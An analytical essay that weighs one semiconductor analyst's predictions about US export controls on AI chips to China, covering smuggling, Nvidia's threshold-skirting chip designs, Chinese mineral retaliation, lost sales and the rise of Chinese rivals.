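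The controls also seem to have caused only a modest delay, since Nvidia's B200, then among its newest chips, was widely available on China's black market by mid-2025. They have done more to limit how many chips China gets. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, after two years of large-scale smuggling. By Reinsch's standard, enforcement has had some success, but it will have little effect on a Chinese laboratory that needs a few hundred of the best chips and can pay double.

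### Renting chips abroad

Inspectors looking for missing servers would also overlook Chinese companies that use chips abroad instead of importing them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that *Fortune* (2025) covered that June. Renting computing power this way was generally legal at the time, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate.

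Goldberg's remark about Malaysian data centres did not distinguish smuggling chips from renting them, but the two need different remedies. Inspectors can catch smuggling by counting servers. The government had to forbid rental before it could stop it, and began to do so with the November 2026 rule. That rule depends on what suppliers know about their customers, so shell companies may become as useful for renting chips as they have been for buying them.

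### Whether allies would join

In early 2023 Goldberg said on The Circuit that he was fairly confident all of America's allies would join the controls and that China would be very isolated. He thought Chinese diplomats had no goodwill to draw on after years of insulting their host countries. He expected the controls to hurt ASML a lot, but thought the Dutch government probably saw things differently from the company. He thought a formal technology alliance would be harder, because companies can resist a government in ways that armies cannot.

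He was largely right. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same that September for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print through a thin layer of water. Chinese foundries had time to stock up because these controls came nine to eleven months after America's. Schneider later observed that the Biden administration limited how hard it pressed its allies on equipment because it wanted to stay on good terms with them.

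By April 2025 Goldberg was much less confident. President Trump had just announced tariffs on most of the world, and Goldberg feared that Europeans no longer trusted the United States to lead a coalition against China. He had seen the mood in Chinese media turn from fear to optimism overnight. He also mentioned a report that the Dutch government had taken back software keys that let American officials block China's use of ASML's best machines, but gave no source. Reinsch agreed about the damage and expected Japan and South Korea to be the most reluctant partners.

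Tariffs may well have cost America trust, but they did not stop a European government from acting against Chinese ownership when it saw its own interests at risk. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. American officials had warned that the company's Chinese chief executive stood in the way of an exemption from US restrictions, but the Dutch said they were acting on their own concerns about the company.

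### China's retaliation

Goldberg told the 2022 panel that "China doesn't have a lot of great levers to respond with anytime soon." An opinion piece in The Hill, *China’s retaliation playbook can’t meet the US export control challenge*, similarly found that Beijing's usual methods offered "no obvious response", although RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022) warned of more aggressive retaliation later. The first months supported Goldberg's view. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* judged that China's response had fallen far short of US actions until Beijing opened a security review of the American memory maker Micron.

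Goldberg expected China's position to improve. Before the panel, he had written that batteries, power systems and industrial equipment such as machine tools, lasers and robots might one day give China some leverage. On The Circuit, he named batteries first and mentioned minerals only in passing.

Minerals gave China a stronger means of retaliation. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in August 2023. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which car motors and many machines need. Ford had to halt a Chicago plant for a week in May. That October Beijing announced much wider controls, which covered some advanced lithium batteries and foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Goldberg's "anytime soon" prediction therefore held for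 ten months if gallium counts as serious retaliation, and for two and a half years if only rare earths do.

Goldberg was too quick to dismiss older chips. When Bajarin suggested on The Circuit that China's capacity to make them might give it leverage, Goldberg replied that this capacity was no longer scarce and that prices at Chinese foundries had fallen by at least half. But he also said that an American company trying to leave China would get stuck on packaging and testing, and this proved to be the weak point. After the Dutch took over Nexperia, China blocked exports of the simple chips that the company packages there, and carmakers soon ran short.

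Retaliation has also weakened enforcement directly. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. This would have made it much harder for a listed company to escape the restrictions by moving business into a new subsidiary. China announced its wider rare earth controls ten days later, and in November the two governments suspended both measures for a year.

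## What Nvidia's China chips and lost sales mean for US firms

### How Nvidia fits a chip to a rule

Because a rule on chips has to state numerical limits, a designer can stay under them by cutting whichever feature matters least. The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that met two thresholds. According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, these were a data exchange rate with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second and a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 (312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers) and a link that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

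Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the link and leaving the processor unchanged. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* reports that the link runs at 400 gigabytes a second. The chip still scored 4,992, but it now met only one of the test's two conditions. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reports that Chinese dealers were advertising products containing the A800 about a month after the rules came out.

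Observers disagreed about how much performance the buyers lost. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, so a slow link leaves them idle. Wayne Lam of the research firm CCS Insight considered the A800 a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. SemiAnalysis thought performance in real AI work was nearly identical, and noted that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so SemiAnalysis was probably closer to the truth, at least for engineers willing to write software to work around the slow link.

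In 2023 BIS dropped the link test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, and both chips now needed one. BIS also set lower limits that depended on performance density, or score per square millimetre. The H20 stayed below these limits, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. At that density a chip needed a licence if it scored 2,400 or more, and the limit dropped to 1,600 only for chips with a density of at least 3.2. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing power, called this the typical game, in which the government draws lines and "new chips get created right below those lines."

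| Chip | Processing score | Link (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 does only about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But the 2023 limits did not cover memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 and more of it. A trained model writes its answer piece by piece and has to read its parameters from memory for each piece, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. An H20 can therefore produce a long answer for a single user faster than an H100 can, and newer models that reason at length before answering generate a lot of text this way.

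The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued against the chip under a different rule. Its *The H20 Problem* concluded in April 2025 that the exports already violated restrictions on supercomputers, which depend on what a buyer builds rather than on the individual chip. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the same thing. Nvidia did not have to weaken the H200, because Washington changed its licensing policy to allow exports of the full chip.

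Goldberg does not appear to have commented publicly on the A800 or the H800. In May 2026 he offered paying subscribers of his newsletter an assessment of the restrictions on GPU sales to China. The teaser in Digits to Dollars' *D2D Newsletter* included the question of whether the restrictions were working, which he answered "Sortof. Maybe. Possibly not."

### What the controls have cost Nvidia

In the week of the H20 restriction, Goldberg told ChinaTalk that he was confused to see President Trump treat Nvidia as an adversary. He asked why Trump would go after the American company that leads in AI computing if the goal was to win the AI race. He hoped it was a negotiating posture. Reinsch agreed and compared Nvidia to the banks of 2008, which governments had considered too big to fail.

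Whether this is a contradiction depends on what winning means. If it means that American companies sell most of the world's AI chips, blocking Nvidia's sales makes winning harder. But if it means that American labs have far more computing power than Chinese ones, every chip Nvidia sells to Alibaba narrows the lead. Goldberg did not say which he meant.

Goldberg also said that each new wave of sanctions cost Nvidia billions in revenue, and that Nvidia and ASML were hit hardest. The first wave did not cost Nvidia billions. In August 2022 the company warned that about $400 million of quarterly sales to China were at risk, according to Fortune (2023), and its A800 chip soon made up for much of this. The October 2023 rules hurt more. China's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue fell from a fifth or more to around a twentieth in the following quarter, although growth elsewhere more than covered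 the loss.

The H20 restriction fits his description best. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading when the company said it expected a $5.5 billion charge. The final charge was $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts that Nvidia could not sell elsewhere. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia also lost $2.5 billion of H20 sales that quarter, yet its total revenue rose 69% from a year earlier.

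In May 2025 Goldberg told Sternlicht that TSMC was already making as many Nvidia chips as it could. If so, each order that Nvidia cannot fill in China frees capacity for a customer elsewhere, and the company loses little except time. The exception is a stock of finished chips designed for China, which is why the sudden H20 decision was so expensive.

Goldberg's most quoted figure comes from his remark that if he ran Qualcomm, Nvidia or Broadcom, he would worry about losing the 10–20% of revenue that goes through China. But he was answering a question about tariffs, and was thinking of Chinese counter-tariffs as well as American ones. The range was about right for Nvidia, which got 13% of its revenue from China in the year that ended in January 2025, but far too low for Qualcomm, which sells processors to most of China's big phone makers.

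China has since become a small part of Nvidia's business. It accounted for more than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, according to The Wire China's *The AI Lockout* (2023). In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had dropped from 95% to zero. Licensed sales in 2026 raised that share a little, but they brought in only $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of Nvidia's reported total revenue of $115.8 billion. Stacy Rasgon, who covers the company for the research firm Bernstein, puts direct sales to China at about 8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon Downgrades Nvidia After Jensen Huang's Exit* (2026). That figure presumably includes products other than the licensed chips.

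Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year with very little of its sales coming from China, so the controls have not crippled it. They have cost it a market that would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars a year by now if both governments allowed free trade, though it is hard to say how much of that would have added to Nvidia's total sales, because TSMC can make only so many chips.

### From a lost sale to a lasting rival

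Goldberg's more serious argument is that lost American sales help fund Chinese competitors. When American companies leave a market, either because the US government bans the sale or because a tariff prices them out, Chinese customers still need chips. They buy them from Huawei or from one of China's 20 to 30 GPU companies, which he thought were not exceptional yet but were improving. The sales bring these firms cash and make it easier for them to raise more, which they spend on research. Their next chips are better and win more customers. By the time the Americans can return, he said, the new rivals are "impossible to dislodge."

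Goldberg worked out the financial part of this argument for analog chips and then applied it to GPUs. He didn't explain why a rival is so hard to remove, but software is one likely reason. A company that has rewritten its programs to run on Huawei's chips would have to pay to move them back to Nvidia's.

Nvidia had made a similar argument years earlier. According to The Wire China, the company's annual report warned that the 2022 requirements might benefit competitors and encourage Chinese customers to look for alternatives, including from suppliers in China, Europe and Israel. Nvidia had an interest in making this argument, but the argument could still be correct.

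The weakest part of the argument is the claim that somebody will fill the gap. A Chinese rival needs chips to sell as well as customers, and other US controls limit the tools and memory that Huawei can get. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind. More revenue would help Huawei with design and software, but it still could not buy an EUV machine.

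The H20 ban left open the TSMC loophole that Schneider complains about, as well as gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools. The government was therefore giving Huawei customers while still letting the company obtain what it needed to supply them. Goldberg's argument is a strong objection to that combination, but a much weaker one to a policy that restricts chips and tools together.

A second reply is that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, notes that Beijing was seeking self-reliance long before 2022. It set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Reinsch told Goldberg that the controls had sped up China's strategy rather than changed it. Goldberg more or less accepted this, but said that permanent Chinese competition had been probable, not certain,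 before the controls pushed many sectors "past the point of no return."

Rhodium Group, Goujon's firm, doubts that renewed sales would undo the damage. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales in 2025, the firm's *Back to the Future* described this as an attempt to return to the situation before October 2022. It argued that keeping China dependent on American technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. But Rhodium also blamed the Biden controls for having "turbocharged" that drive, a view close to Goldberg's.

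Events have supported Rhodium's view. In August 2025 Chinese regulators urged companies not to buy the H20, demand collapsed and Nvidia halted production, according to Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia's B30A Could Destroy the U.S.'s AI Advantage*. Beijing then held back most of the H200s in 2026. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that several large internet firms had obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

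Those purchases suggest that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Domestic suppliers owe much of their position to the Chinese government keeping out a better product, and less to any hold over their customers. Nvidia loses the sales either way, but the Chinese government's role changes what American policy can achieve. Washington could have avoided pushing Chinese buyers towards Huawei in 2022 or 2023, but it can't bring them back now just by issuing licences.

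Nvidia's new leadership seems to have accepted this. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the new leaders as much more cautious about China than Huang was, and reports that the board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

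### Analog chips and the tariffs

Goldberg was most worried about analog chips, and here he mainly blamed tariffs. He told ChinaTalk that about 500 Chinese companies compete in analog and other trailing-edge products. China's counter-tariffs had made chips from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices much more expensive there just as Chinese firms were adding a lot of new production capacity. He expected several of these firms to become strong enough to compete worldwide, where low costs and cheap capital would help them undercut foreign firms. He thought this would have taken another five years without the tariffs.

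Goldberg thought Texas Instruments would probably cope because it had spent about $10 billion over five years to lower its costs. He was more concerned about Analog Devices and ON Semiconductor in the United States and about STMicroelectronics, Infineon and NXP in Europe. Sales to China's electric car makers had been the strong part of these companies' business, and he expected them to lose much of it. American tariffs could not protect those sales, because the customers were in China.

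China cut its counter-tariff on American goods from 125% to 10% in May 2025, about a month after imposing it. Goldberg had argued that the damage would last regardless of negotiations, because Chinese firms that became competitive in the meantime would stay competitive. A month seems too short for a car maker to test and adopt a new chip, let alone for the industry to change permanently. His argument looks stronger if the tariffs were one of several pressures, and he did say that Chinese companies had been replacing foreign chips since about 2018, at roughly one percentage point of the market a year.

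Export controls may have contributed more to this than Goldberg allowed. They kept Chinese foundries from buying the best tools, so those foundries could expand freely mainly in older processes, which are used to make most analog chips. The controls do not restrict sales of ordinary analog chips to China, but they may have helped create the Chinese capacity that now competes with American analog chips.

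### Toolmakers

In 2022, American toolmakers expected to lose a lot of sales. Lam Research told investors that October that the new rules would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Yet China accounted for 42% of its sales in the year to June 2024, up from 26% the year before. Chinese foundries were buying machines for older processes and stocking up before the rules tightened. ASML, which Goldberg named with Nvidia as the main victim, nearly tripled its sales of machines to China in 2023, even though it could not sell its most advanced ones there.

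Those figures make the controls look less harmful to toolmakers than they are, because companies that stock up today buy less later. Chinese competitors have also grown quickly. Naura, which makes machines for etching and depositing thin films, roughly doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024. Toolmaking is probably a better example of Goldberg's mechanism than Nvidia's chip business, since a toolmaker can start with easier machines for older factories and use the income to attempt harder ones.

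### The sell rating

Less than two weeks after the April 2025 conversation, Goldberg began covering Nvidia for Seaport with a sell rating and a price target of $100, about 8% below the market price. He thought Nvidia was among the companies benefiting most from AI spending, but that its prospects were "well understood and largely priced into the stock," according to Ashraf in *Nvidia Gets A Rare 'Sell' Rating On Wall Street*.

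China was a minor part of Goldberg's case for selling Nvidia shares. In May he gave Sternlicht three reasons: Nvidia's growth was levelling off, TSMC had no more capacity to give it, and trade policy was volatile, including tariffs and disputes with other trading partners as well as export controls. He preferred Broadcom, which helps Google and other large cloud companies design their own AI chips. Because he was telling clients to sell Nvidia, it is hard to dismiss his defence of the company against the government as salesmanship.

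By early 2026 Goldberg had raised his target to $140, still about 21% below the market price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Faces Wall Street's Only Sell Rating*. That implies a share price of about $177, far above his original target. His reasons had also changed, and he now cited opaque accounting, Nvidia's large commitments to pay for cloud computing and invest in other companies, and competition from Google's chips.

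Goldberg was wrong about Nvidia's growth. The company's quarterly revenue has more than doubled since he said it was levelling off, and TSMC evidently found more capacity.

China eventually hurt Nvidia in a way that had little to do with lost sales. Huang had spent two years cultivating the Trump administration and lobbying for exports, and Goldberg suggested in a November 2026 note that this had begun to backfire. Nvidia's board was then investigating Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of working for China. MarketWatch reported that Goldberg saw "an organized political campaign" against Huang and nobody who could readily replace him. Huang resigned that week, and the shares fell sharply. Rasgon then withdrew his buy rating, citing Nvidia's dependence on one person and the open government investigations.
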